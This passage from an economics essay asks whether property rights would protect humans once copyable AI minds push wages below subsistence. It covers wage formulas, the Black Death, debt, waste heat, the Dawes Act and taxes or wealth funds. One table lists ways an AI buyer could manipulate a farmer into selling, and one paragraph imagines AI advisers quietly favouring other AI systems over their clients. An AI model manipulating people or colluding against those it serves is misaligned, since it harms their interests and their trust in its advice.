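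Ownership matters more if wages stay somewhat above running costs, as Hanson thinks they would, because free ems could then save the difference and would have a lot of time to do it.

Caplan also worried that humanlike ems would rob humans. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of doing so, the chance would be about 40 percent in each human year, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. Secure property rights would rule out robbery, but the calculation also applies to lawful changes. If each generation had the same chance of voting for a heavy tax on human-owned land, landowners could hardly count on keeping their income for a decade.

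### Innovation against copying

Population has not always grown faster than output. In Barnett's wage formula, if workers and capital both grow at an annual rate n on fixed land, productivity must grow by (1 + n)ᶜ − 1 each year to keep wages from falling, where c is the exponent on land.

| Growth in the number of workers | Productivity growth needed if c is 0.05 | Productivity growth needed if c is 0.25 |
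|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 0.05 percent a year | 0.25 percent a year |
| 30 percent a year | 1.3 percent a year | 6.8 percent a year |
| Doubling every month | 52 percent a year | 700 percent a year |

The first row resembles human population growth, which modern innovation easily outpaces. Productivity might also keep up in the second row, especially if land matters as little as it does now. In the third row, which is close to Hanson's economy, productivity would have to grow at a rate no country has ever approached.

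As Barnett notes, copied minds can also do research, so while there is still plenty to discover, doubling the workers and machines could more than double output on the same land. He expects competition among the extra workers for land and energy to outweigh this gain once technology nears its physical limits, because extra researchers will then discover less and less.

Innovation raises wages only temporarily, because higher wages encourage copying. If productivity doubled in the hypothetical economy, the wage would double to $6,000, and making more copies would be profitable until the wage fell back to $3,000. There would then be 40,000 workers, and total rent would have risen from $30 million to $120 million, so landowners would receive all of the lasting gain. Workers benefit only while inventions arrive faster than companies can build computers to run more copies.

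Other inventions make minds cheaper to run, and these harm human workers from the start. Halving the running cost would lower the wage to $1,500 and double total rent to $60 million. Barnett thinks there is a lot of room for such savings. People did not evolve to do modern jobs, and they tire, lose concentration and forget things. An AI system without these weaknesses could do more work on the same energy, even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

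Barnett's argument is fairly convincing about the order of events but gives little indication of when they would happen. If physical limits are centuries away, copying will affect people alive now only if it outpaces the growth of resources. So how fast companies can add computers and power plants matters more this century than the physical limits do.

### England before and after the Black Death

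Something like the reverse happened in England in the fourteenth century, when plague killed a large part of the population and left the land untouched. Tribune's *How the Black Death Changed the World* (2020) relays an estimate that England and Wales had 5.75 million people in 1300 and 3 million a century later. If the theory is right, wages should have risen and rents fallen.

Clark (2016) found in *Microbes and Markets* that by the fifteenth century real farm wages averaged about 64 percent above their level before the plague, and that real land rents fell. Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351, making it illegal to pay more than the old rates, and real wages did not rise until the 1370s. According to *Plagued by dear labour* (2014), some lords abandoned their holdings, and others had to accept tenants on almost any terms.

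Landowners had done best when people were many and land was scarce. Around 1300, workers were poor because there were so many of them, and their numbers made land valuable. This didn't require anyone to steal from them. Property rights weren't fully respected, though, since many peasants were serfs who owed their lords unpaid work, and the law later tried to hold wages down. But wages rose despite the law when the population fell, which strengthens the evidence that they depended on the number of workers.

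Another possible explanation is that better farming raised wages. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 and found no growth before 1600. They concluded that population swings caused by plague had heavily influenced real wages. Productivity then grew by about 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800, and by 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. But real wages stagnated in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries because the population grew so fast, so workers gained little from innovation for several generations.

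Two findings are more encouraging. Much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution came from land becoming less important in production, and something similar could happen again if machines need little land. The link between population growth and wages was also weak enough that wages could stay away from subsistence level for long periods.

The second finding is not very reassuring where minds are easy to copy. English workers kept their gains for generations partly because the population took centuries to recover. If lords in 1350 could have copied their best ploughmen, they would have replaced the missing workers before the next harvest. Wages would hardly have risen, and the lords would have kept collecting their rents.

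### The owner who never has to sell

The most important reply is that competition can't remove an owner who never has to sell anything. Competitors can take a shop's customers or a laborer's job, but a family that lives off its own farm needs neither. Even if a trillion digital minds want the farm and each could use it better, the family can refuse every offer.

This seems right. Malthusian pressure affects people through what they must sell and buy, so the family would notice it only as rising offers for the land.

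But few people own property of this kind. Competitors can make more computers and robots, which lowers what the owners of existing ones earn. Shareholders never have to sell their shares, but their dividends stop if a better company takes their company's customers. Like homeowners, shareholders have to buy food, and how much farmland they can pay for depends on their share of total income.

The farm family may also have bills that it can't pay in grain. If a county taxes land at 1 percent of its market value and that value rises tenfold, the tax rises tenfold too. The family could rent out a field to pay it and still be well off, but a family with just enough land to feed itself could not spare the field.

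### Heirs, children and debts

Even without competition from digital minds, a family that never sells its land can outgrow it. Suppose that each adult in a community owns one hectare (10,000 square meters), couples have three children, and the children inherit equal parts. Three people then share every two hectares, so each generation has a third less land per person than its parents had. A person needs about 620 square meters of average grain land to stay alive. The sixth generation of heirs would have 878 square meters each and the seventh only 585. If generations are 30 years apart, the heirs would have too little land to live on after about 200 years.

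The result depends heavily on family size. With two children per couple, average holdings never shrink. With 2.2 children, they would fall below the minimum after about 30 generations, or 900 years, and with fewer than two they would grow. Birth rates in many countries are now below two, so this danger looks remote.

A reader of Caplan's 2011 post replied that low birth rates might not last. If artificial wombs made very large families possible, someone would eventually want one and pass the desire on, and people with that desire would come to outnumber everyone else. The same selection favors minds that copy themselves quickly, but it works much more slowly among humans. Property rights also limit its effects on other families. The descendants of a couple with 12 children would become poor, but their neighbors would have no duty to share their land. Over centuries, a community whose families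 started out equal could end up with a few comfortable families and many people with too little land.

Some families have kept an estate whole by leaving it all to one heir, usually the eldest son. The other children could support themselves by working, for instance as soldiers, clerks or priests. If copied minds pushed wages below what a human needs to live on, those children would depend on the heir's generosity.

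This process would end at Korinek's largest human population. If 100 landowners started with $303,000 each and every couple had three children, the population would reach about 4,290 in roughly ten generations, and everyone would then have $10,000. Humans would be back in the Malthusian condition even though they had never lost their land and machines were producing more than ever.

Debt can force an owner to sell land within a single lifetime. Suppose a farmer borrows $1,000 against the farm for medical treatment in an economy that doubles every month, as Hanson imagines. A lender who could double the money elsewhere each month would ask for a similar return, so after a year without payments the farmer would owe about $4.1 million. The land might have risen in value just as quickly, but a farmer who eats the harvest collects no rent and would have to sell or let part of the farm to repay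 the loan.

Even slower growth could cause trouble. At 30 percent interest, a debt multiplies about fourteenfold in ten years. A loan at a low fixed rate would protect the farmer until it fell due, and an owner with no debts and some savings might never need to borrow. The people most likely to borrow are those whose land barely supports them, since one failed harvest or serious illness would use up whatever they had. If they miss their payments, the lender can claim the land they put up as security, and a court that respects property would order them to hand it over.

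## Lawful losses and necessities nobody owns

A family that owns its farm outright and has no debts still depends on rain, breathable air, sunlight and summers cool enough for its crops, none of which it owns. The fourth premise of the argument from secure property is that such things stay available. The fifth is that owners do not part with what they own.

### Water and sunlight

Courts have already heard cases in which one owner's lawful activity deprived neighbors of something they relied on. In the 1990s a bottled-water company in Texas pumped so much groundwater that nearby wells ran low. The neighbors sued, but in 1999 the state's Supreme Court sided with the company because Texas generally lets landowners pump water from beneath their land even if this drains a neighbor's well. In 1959 a Florida court let the Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach build a tower that would shade the pool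 of the hotel beside it, because landowners have no general right to sunlight across someone else's land. English law protects light better, since windows can gain a right to it after 20 years, but it doesn't extend this protection to open fields.

The losers in both American cases kept their titles. A farmer with dry wells and shaded fields would keep his too.

Sunlight could become a larger problem if machines collected it in space, because no property title reserves the light that reaches Earth for the people living there. The Earth receives so little of the Sun's output that the collectors' owners would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for it, and slight goodwill or a small payment might be enough to persuade them.

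### Waste heat

The climate is the shared necessity whose limits are easiest to calculate. Nearly all the energy people and machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth has to warm up a little to radiate the extra heat into space. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules) and the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 5,474,000 exajoules a year. The Earth reflects 30 percent of that sunlight and absorbs about 3.8 million exajoules, so energy use adds about one part in 6,000 to the heat the planet already absorbs.

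Waste heat adds little warming. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from greenhouse gases. Research reported by Oxford's Environmental Change Institute found that 25 years of waste heat had roughly the effect of one year of greenhouse warming.

Now suppose that waste heat reaches 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, which would take about 60 times today's energy use. The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, and a formula that Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, builds on this law simplifies to:

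warming in °C = 255 × ((1 + x)^¼ − 1)

Here x is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, and 255 is the temperature, in kelvin, that the Earth would have without greenhouse gases.

| Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming by the formula | Years to get there at 3 percent growth | At 15 percent | At 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.6 °C | 139 | 29 | 16 |
| 10 percent | 6 °C | 217 | 46 | 24 |
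| 100 percent | 48 °C | 295 | 62 | 33 |

The scenario in the first row adds about 2.4 watts per square meter, nearly as much as greenhouse gases add now. The formula probably understates the warming, as Balbi and Lingam say of a similar one, because it leaves out effects such as the extra water vapor that warmer air holds. Climate scientists commonly estimate that doubling carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.9 watts per square meter, would warm the planet by about 3 °C. At that rate, the 2.4 watts in the first row would warm it by nearly 2 °C.

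People could survive the conditions in the first row, though poor farmers in hot countries would suffer. At 30 percent growth, the conditions in the second row would follow within nine years, leaving little time to respond. Waste heat at least stops soon after the machines do, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

This danger depends on where the energy comes from. Solar panels on the ground mostly use light that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so they add much less heat. Solar farms on the world's barren land could also supply only 280 terawatts, far short of the roughly 1,200 terawatts that make up 1 percent of absorbed sunlight. Machines could reach that level by burning fuel, splitting or fusing atoms, or beaming power down from space. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion plants could use, to supply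 that level for about 400 million years. Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner (2019), in *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions*, also suggest that fusion could prolong or speed up the growth of energy use.

Murphy doesn't think the world economy will ever grow enough for waste heat to become a real concern. He expects energy use to peak, possibly within decades, because the human population will stop growing and fossil fuels will run short. Copied minds running on fusion power would remove both reasons. Energy use might still grow more slowly than the economy. If the economy grew 30 percent a year and machines got 10 percent more out of each unit of energy every year, waste heat would take about 25 years to reach 1 percent, instead of 16. Moving computers into space would keep their heat off the Earth.

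Barnett, who favors giving AI systems legal freedoms, has written that he would not consider a transition peaceful if they stole human wealth or heated the atmosphere until everyone died. But a company that runs a reactor on its own land and sells the power under contract has stolen nothing, so a rule against theft would not stop it from heating the atmosphere.

### What nuisance and pollution law would protect

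Property law restrains owners from harming their neighbors. Someone who unreasonably interferes with the use of another person's land commits a nuisance, and a court can order them to stop or pay damages. If one data center blew hot air over one orchard until the trees died, the orchard's owner would have a good case.

Courts sometimes award property owners money for damage without ordering the damage to stop. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbors of a New York cement plant proved that its dirt, smoke and vibration damaged their property. The state's highest court let the plant keep running if it paid them once for the permanent damage, partly because closing it would have cost far more than the neighbors were losing. AI owners whose plants earned thousands of times more than the surrounding farms could make the same argument.

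Nuisance law also works badly when millions of sources each add a little harm. In 2011 the US Supreme Court dismissed federal nuisance claims by several states against power companies over greenhouse gases, because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to regulate those emissions. English law lets only people with rights in the affected land sue for private nuisance, so the landless could not bring such a claim.

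Whether honoring property rights includes protecting owners from heat therefore depends on the kind of harm. It seems fair to include protection against a neighbor who ruins a particular field, since a title to the field would mean little without it. But nobody can work out a limit on the world's total heat from individual titles, and a court that let every landowner veto added heat would have to shut down nearly everything. Some public authority has to choose the limit, so defenders of the argument must also assume that one will.

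### Losing property without being robbed

A family that owns its farm can refuse every offer for the land, but the farm secures its food only as long as it keeps refusing. Suppose a solar company offers $100,000 for a hectare that grows $800 of grain a year. Invested at 5 percent, the money brings in $5,000 a year, about six times the value of the harvest, so the family would have good reason to accept. If grain prices later rise tenfold, the same harvest costs $8,000, and the family's $5,000 a year no longer buys the grain its field used to provide.

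Even rare sales add up if the buyers never sell back. If 2 percent of the remaining human landowners sold each year, only 36 percent would still have their land after 50 years and 13 percent after a century.

Owners can also spend too much without noticing. Suppose shares alternate between gaining 50 percent one year and losing 30 percent the next. They grow only 5 percent every two years, although their average annual return is 10 percent. A shareholder who relies on that average and spends 5 percent of his wealth a year will halve his fortune about every 26 years. A family that borrows to get through a bad year can lose its land even faster.

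Tax on land is harder to avoid than a bad sale or a loan. Let t be the yearly tax as a fraction of the land's price, and n the yearly return, after tax, that buyers require before they will pay that price. The tax then takes this part of the market rent:

t ÷ (t + n)

With t at 1 percent and n at 4 percent, the tax takes a fifth of the rent. On a hectare that a solar company would rent for $20,000 a year, the tax is $4,000, five times the old value of the grain. The owner could cover it by renting out a fifth of the land, however high the rent rose, unless tenants would pay little for only part of the farm. If buyers accept a lower return today because they expect rents to climb, the tax takes a larger share of the rent. With n at 1 percent, it takes half. Many American states soften this by taxing farmland on its value for farming.

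Governments can also buy land from owners who refuse to sell. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a Connecticut city buy people's homes against their will for private development that the city expected to create jobs and tax revenue. Owners receive market value, which is less than the price they would have agreed to, and a family that wanted its field for food would again end up with money. The fear of being next that Assadi describes offers little protection here, since AI owners who know they will receive the full price have less reason to worry.

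Shareholders can lose wealth without selling any shares, because managers control the company's factories and cash. Courts punish managers who embezzle, but they rarely second-guess directors who acted with reasonable care and in good faith, even when those directors approve very generous pay. If managers took 3 percent of a company's value each year, after 25 years shareholders would have less than half of what they would otherwise have had. A board could also reinvest all profits indefinitely, which would suit shareholders who never die better than those who need dividends to buy food.

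### Hard bargaining, persuasion and fraud

Respecting property rights rules out fraud. In most legal systems, fraud requires a knowingly false statement, or something equivalent, that the victim relies on and loses by. Someone can take advantage of a seller in many ways that are not fraud.

| What an AI buyer does to acquire a farm | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Tells the farmer, knowing it to be false, that the county is about to take the land | Fraud |
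| Secretly pays the farmer's own adviser to recommend selling | A breach of the adviser's duty, and the farmer can probably cancel the sale |
| Knows there is lithium under the farm and says nothing | Usually lawful |
| Works out the farmer's lowest acceptable price and offers a dollar more | Lawful |
| Models the farmer's personality and makes a wholly truthful offer in the week after a funeral | Probably lawful |
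| Runs a companion program that the farmer has confided in for ten years, and discloses this | Unclear; the farmer might claim undue influence |

The lithium case has an old precedent. In 1815, a New Orleans merchant got early news that the War of 1812 had ended and bought tobacco from a firm that hadn't heard. The price soon jumped. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the US Supreme Court said the buyer had no duty to share the news but must not mislead the seller.

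Hard bargaining does limited damage. If a farmer would accept $100,000 for land that is worth $1 million to the buyer, a skilled negotiator might get it for $101,000. The farmer misses most of the gain but is still slightly better off by his own judgment. Persuasion can do more damage by changing that judgment. A farmer who had refused to sell at any price might come to think that $50,000 was plenty, and later regret selling.

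Drawing the line differently would be difficult, because people who could cancel any sale they had been talked into would struggle to find buyers. The law tolerates persuasion partly on the assumption that buyers and sellers are roughly equal in skill. A buyer that could reliably predict which words would work on each seller would undermine that assumption, even if it never lied.

### Land under the Dawes Act

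The United States once gave many people with little money full title to land that richer buyers wanted. The Dawes Act of 1887 broke up reservations that tribes had held in common and assigned plots, called allotments, to individual Native Americans. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and local governments could not tax it. The owner would then receive full title, called a fee patent. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior issue the patent early to people he judged "competent" to manage their own affairs.

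Much of the tribes' land loss is weak evidence about voluntary sale. According to nativeland.info's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*, about 60 million acres were "surplus" land left over after allotment, which the government often opened to settlers. HowStuffWorks reports that a further 27 million acres were lost after later laws made allotments easier to sell. The government sold some of that land on behalf of heirs it considered incompetent.

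The fee patents are the closest test of what happens to people who get full title. McMillen (2025), in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, counts more than 32,000 of them issued between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres. In 1907 and 1908 owners applied for patents voluntarily, and the Indian Office, the federal agency in charge, approved nearly every application. In 1908 the office found that 60 percent of the people with patents had already lost their land.

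Those losses were at least partly voluntary. Some applicants presumably wanted a patent because they meant to sell, and some may have been glad they did. But others were cheated. McMillen describes Otoe agency officials who worked with a land dealer to get two dozen people to apply, filled in the forms, charged them for it and ran them into debt. Cato Sells, who later issued patents faster than any other commissioner, wrote in 1920 that many owners soon sold, often for too little, and that many ended up homeless. He had reason to describe the policy favorably, so his account is hard to dismiss.

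The Indian Office later forced about 10,000 patents on people who had not asked for them or had refused them. The land became subject to property tax at once. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in 1928 that she had known she would mortgage or sell the land. "We didn't have the money so had to sell our land," she said. Others mortgaged their land to pay the tax, fell behind on the mortgage and lost the farm. At the Kiowa agency the charge on overdue tax was 18 percent a year, enough to double a debt in a little over four years. One Citizen Potawatomi man learned in 1926 that the county had sold his land for taxes he had never heard of.

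Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe in Idaho, Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe, refused their patents and would not pay the tax. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that full title had not passed to them, because they had never applied for the patents and had refused them. Government lawyers had argued that the promised freedom from tax was itself property, which nobody could take without the owner's consent. The ruling did little for most people, because officials treated anyone who had accepted a patent or mortgaged the land as having consented, even those who had borrowed to pay the unlawful tax. Two later acts of Congress led to about 470 cancellations, less than 5 percent of the forced patents, and offered nothing to people who had already lost their land.

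So the forced patents are mainly evidence of what happens when a government breaks its promises, which would not happen if property rights were honored. The early patents are better evidence against the fifth premise, though fraud and poverty make them a rough test. Land buyers needed no unusual intelligence to acquire farms from people who had little cash, owed tax and often could not read the documents. Their advantages over Native owners were probably smaller than the advantages advanced AI systems would have over most people.

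Losing land could also threaten survival. OSPI (2023), the office that runs Washington state's public schools, reports that John Collier, who became Commissioner of Indian Affairs in 1933 and worked to end allotment, blamed the policy for "poverty bordering on starvation in many areas" and a death rate twice that of white Americans. Collier was arguing for reform, and his claim also covers the surplus land, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sales. But people who lost farms in 1920 could still look for paid work, which people in an automated economy might not find.

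### Rules that change

Another objection is that property law developed around human needs, so digital minds with different needs might lawfully rewrite it. A retired person can live in a valuable apartment partly because most voters have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. Digital minds might not share those reasons for protecting retirees. They could vote for a high tax on land, or even on materials, that applies to everyone equally.

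Under the tax formula above, if t is 16 percent and n is 4 percent, the tax takes 80 percent of the rent. A digital mind that uses its land for the most profitable purpose can pay this out of what it earns there. A family growing grain on the next plot cannot, though both face the same rule and nobody has taken either title. Dividing the proceeds equally would help a great deal if only humans received them. If 8 trillion digital minds also received equal shares, 8 billion humans would collect about 0.1 percent of the money.

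Owners have changed rules in this way before. From colonial times, several American states passed mill acts because legislators thought water mills were worth more than meadows. The acts let someone who built a mill flood the farms upstream if he paid for the damage.

Defenders of secure property can reply that a group that could gain from changing the rules will not necessarily change them. AI landowners would also pay a heavy land tax, and Assadi's fear of being next might make them wary of changing the rules. Human majorities let small groups such as the Amish keep land that others could use more profitably. This reply works fairly well for a tax that falls on every landowner, but less well for rules that cost AI owners nothing, such as a law requiring land to produce a minimum amount of energy per hectare. Courts could help if they treated existing uses as rights that new laws can't remove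 without consent, much as government lawyers argued for the Coeur d'Alene owners, but someone would first have to write those uses into the title.

Even if property rights are honored, the law could change what they allow owners to do, so the argument also depends on property law staying roughly as people know it.

### Trusts and loyal advisers

Owners who fear their own mistakes can put their property in a trust. A trustee holds the title and must manage the property for the named beneficiaries. A spendthrift clause, as American lawyers call it, prevents beneficiaries from selling or pledging their future payments, and prevents most creditors from seizing the money before the trustee pays it out. This protects well against early sales, overspending and most borrowing. A persuasive AI would gain little by manipulating the beneficiary, though it could try the trustee.

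Allotted land again offers some evidence about trusts. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) reports that when Congress ended the allotment program in 1934, it locked more than half of all allotments into trust indefinitely. The ban on sales kept that land off the market, unlike the rest, but owners who could not sell their land could not easily borrow to improve it. The federal government was also not always a good trustee. In 2009 it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement of a lawsuit over how it had handled the money that trust land earned. A trust also cannot stop a compulsory purchase or cool the climate, and people who own nothing have no property to put in one.

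Loyal AI advisers could help people who want to keep control of their property. An adviser as capable as the buyer could spot the lithium, hold out for more than $101,000 and warn the farmer that the offer came suspiciously soon after a funeral. This might not be expensive. If a digital mind costs $3,000 a year to run and 100 households share it, each pays $30. For some decisions the adviser could be less capable than the buyer, because a simple rule never to sell the family's last hectare is enough to protect the farmer from a clever argument for selling it.

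Loyalty is harder to secure than ability. The farmer could pay the adviser a share of his wealth, so that it gained when he did, and sue it if it took bribes. These measures would protect him from crude betrayal, but less so from an adviser that slightly favored other AI systems in thousands of small decisions. He could not judge its work without a second adviser, whose loyalty would be just as uncertain. At some point he would have to rely on an adviser's values, and Hanson had offered law as a way to avoid that.

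## Arrangements that could fill the gaps

Trusts and loyal advisers can help people keep what they have, but someone who starts with nothing needs others to provide income or assets. Governments already do this for hundreds of millions of people. Whether they could do it for everyone in an automated economy depends partly on the cost.

### The cost of supporting everyone

An income of $10,000 a year at American prices is slightly more per person than the US poverty line for a family of four. For 8.2 billion people, that income would total $82 trillion a year, about 41 percent of the roughly $200 trillion the world produces at the same prices. Wages now cover much of the $82 trillion. Under full automation, nearly all of it would have to come from owning property or from transfers.

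Let G be the number of times larger the economy has become, and m the part of the $10,000 that buys things whose prices rise in step with output. The bill then takes this fraction of output:

41 percent × ((1 − m) ÷ G + m)

| World output compared with today | Prices stay constant | Prices rise in step with output for a tenth of the budget | Prices rise in step with output for the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
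| The same | 41 percent | 41 percent | 41 percent |
| 10 times larger | 4.1 percent | 7.8 percent | 41 percent |
| 100 times larger | 0.4 percent | 4.5 percent | 41 percent |
| 1,000 times larger | 0.04 percent | 4.1 percent | 41 percent |

If prices stay constant, a world 100 times richer could support everyone on 0.4 percent of its output. That is a small share, but that doesn't guarantee anyone will pay it. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income in foreign aid, and few do. If the price of everything people need rises as fast as output, growth won't reduce the share needed to support them.

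The middle case seems the most realistic, since automation can make clothes and medicine cheaper but can't add land. In that case, the cost levels off at about 4 percent of output, a slightly smaller share than the United States now spends on Social Security.

### Cash, funds and shares

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that supports them. Charity gives them none. With a universal basic income, the government pays everybody cash, and people influence companies only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on the public's behalf, so the state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, each person owns shares directly. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving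 people machines with off switches, which they could use much as workers can now go on strike.

Charity, a basic income and shares would all give an income to people who own nothing, but they could fail in different ways. Charity lasts only as long as the owners' goodwill. Trammell and Ho describe a world in which robot owners cooperate with each other only if each of them gives money to everyone else every year. Any shock or renegotiation could end the arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A basic income depends on a government that keeps paying and can still tax companies. Shares are less vulnerable to a change of government, but people can sell them or lose them on a bad investment.

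Some versions of basic capital limit sales because people who sell their stake lose the income from it. If a woman's $250,000 stake pays 4 percent, she receives $10,000 a year. If she sells half, her income falls to $5,000 a year. A basic income has the same weakness if people can borrow against future payments, and Trammell and Ho note that American law already forbids borrowing against Social Security. These limits also hurt someone who needs a large sum for an operation. A milder rule might let people sell only what they own beyond the amount that pays for necessities. Limits that come with a gift, as in a trust, are easy to reconcile with respect for property, but forbidding people to sell what they already own is a bigger intrusion.

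The alternative is to give people cash and let them choose whether to buy shares or a farm. Trammell and Ho see the appeal but give several reasons against it. People might save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone from domination by the very rich, so people who buy no shares would leave others more exposed to it. And a large public fund might be able to make investments that small savers cannot.

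### Alaska, Norway and accounts for American children

Alaska voters created a wealth fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue, and the fund now pays for a cash dividend. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund holds $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 for each resident. The $3.8 billion the fund sent to the state was about two thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. The 2026 dividend is $1,000, plus $200 toward energy costs, and will go to nearly 600,000 people, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). That comes to about $720 million, less than a fifth of what the fund sent to the state.

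The dividend has varied far more than the fund has. *A Stimulus Checks Program That Paid $3,284 in Recent Years* (Loria, 2026) lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024. The $1,000 paid in 2025 was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). For 2026 the governor proposed about $3,600, which would have used up about half of the state's savings. Some legislators thought that unwise while oil prices were low, and others wanted the money for schools. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that legislators must approve the dividend each year like any other spending, so Alaskans have no property right to it. The payment could fall by two thirds even if the courts enforced every property title in the state.

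Norway's fund is much larger and pays no dividend. At the end of 2024 it was worth about $1.7 trillion, or roughly $310,000 per person. The government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which it estimates at 3 percent a year. That comes to about $9,300 per person, close to the $10,000 standard, but Norwegians receive it as hospitals, schools and pensions. The fund holds about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. In 2024 the government declined to let it invest in private companies, so it could miss some of the fastest growth.

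The United States has begun giving children shares of their own. A 2025 law created Trump Accounts, investment accounts that opened to contributions in July 2026. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each American child born from 2025 through 2028, and families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track American stock indexes, and children generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18.

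This is a small form of universal basic capital with a temporary limit on selling. If the shares return 7 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 in 18 years, which pays about $135 a year at 4 percent. A family that also adds $5,000 every year would have a further $170,000, which pays $6,800 a year. So the accounts help most when parents have money to spare, and they do nothing for adults who own nothing.

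Paying everyone in the world $10,000 a year at a 4 percent yield would take a fund of about $2,050 trillion, roughly ten years of world output. Nobody could build that fund today. But if share prices rose a hundredfold during automation, a fund now worth $20.5 trillion would be large enough, provided that food didn't become much more expensive and governments bought the shares before the rise.

### Taxing land and other fixed resources

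Governments need money to build funds or pay a basic income. Economists have long favored taxing land because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land available. If the best tenant will pay $20,000 a year for a field and the government takes half, the landlord can't raise the rent without losing the tenant, and can't gain by leaving the field empty. The same tax on factories would lead investors to build fewer of them.

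Korinek and Stiglitz apply this to AI. A government could tax the rents that machines push up and use the money to compensate workers, which would leave everybody better off than before the machines came. They extend the argument to factories and equipment that people built before AI made them more valuable, because the owners did nothing to earn the increase. They acknowledge that officials would have to distinguish old capital from new. Investors who had seen one windfall taxed might also expect the next one to be taxed and so build less.

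A land tax also helps with rising prices. If people rent 12 percent of the world's land, measured by value, they pay 12 percent of all rent. A 12 percent tax on all rent raises that same amount, however expensive land becomes. Equal payments from the tax would help the family that grows its own food and can't pay a tax in grain. If its land is worth no more per family member than the world average per person, the family gets back at least as much as it pays.

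The tax can't raise more than the rent because, as Trammell and Patel point out, nobody would want to own land if the tax were higher than the rent. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of income, and they conclude that taxing them cannot contain inequality. Survival requires much less. If prices stayed constant, a tax that took four fifths of that 5 percent could pay everyone $10,000 a year once the economy was about ten times larger. If the goods that made up a tenth of that budget rose in price with output, the tax would fall slightly short however much the economy grew, unless the resource share also rose, as it probably would if land became that expensive.

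The main cost falls on people who own land when the government announces the tax. A permanent tax that takes four fifths of the rent cuts the land's price by about four fifths, so a farmer who has just bought a field loses most of the purchase price. Later buyers pay the lower price, so they lose nothing. Officials also have to separate the value of the land from the value of improvements such as irrigation. And a tax on Norwegian land would not feed a landless family in Bangladesh unless Norwegians agreed to share the revenue. Trammell and Patel expect transfers between countries to become more valuable under full automation, but call the hope for them utopian.

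### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel would tax capital itself, at higher rates for larger fortunes and in every country at once. If only one country did so, investors could build new factories elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about ten years at a 5 percent return, or after one year at a 100 percent return. A country that attracted capital this quickly might soon outgrow all the others combined, and they could no longer pressure it to join the tax.

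Albrecht thinks a capital tax would hurt workers even if every country took part. Savers who earn too little after tax will spend more and invest less, so some machines don't get built. For example, suppose savers insist on 4 percent a year after tax, and machines lose 6 percent of their value annually. Without a tax, companies add machines until the last one earns 10 percent. With a 50 percent tax on profits after subtracting wear, the last machine has to earn 14 percent. If workers receive 65 percent of output, as in a standard textbook model, the number of machines falls by about 40 percent and wages fall by about 17 percent. For every $100 of output before the tax, workers lose about $11 in wages and the tax raises about $8, so workers are worse off even if they receive all the revenue.

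This objection is strong while most people live on wages. Under full automation there are few wages left to lose, and the main drawback is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel concede. If machines return 30 percent a year and their owners spend 2 percent of their wealth, the economy grows 28 percent a year. A 10 percent tax on the return, with all the revenue spent on living costs, would lower growth to 25 percent. After 20 years the economy would be 38 percent smaller than without the tax, but still 87 times larger than at the start. People who own nothing would gain greatly from the tax.

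Trammell and Patel also describe a flat tax on consumption, which the government would pay out equally to everyone. It would distort much less because it treats spending now and later alike, so it doesn't discourage saving. They reject it as a complete solution because ownership would still become concentrated, but that matters less if the aim is only to keep people fed. A more serious problem is that patient owners spend very little. If AI owners earn 30 percent a year and spend half a percent of their wealth, a 25 percent tax on their spending raises only about 0.4 percent of their income. That would be just enough to keep people fed in a world 100 times richer with constant prices. Legislators would also have to decide whether a digital mind's electricity counts as consumption or as a business expense.

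Inheritance taxes have a similar weakness, because an owner who never dies leaves no estate to tax. Trammell and Patel favor heavy taxes on large inheritances because people care less about leaving money to their heirs than about spending it themselves, so such taxes discourage less saving.

### Land reserved for humans

Governments could also give people land they are not allowed to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz call such land a human "reservation". It would protect people from rising prices and from tempting offers to buy it.

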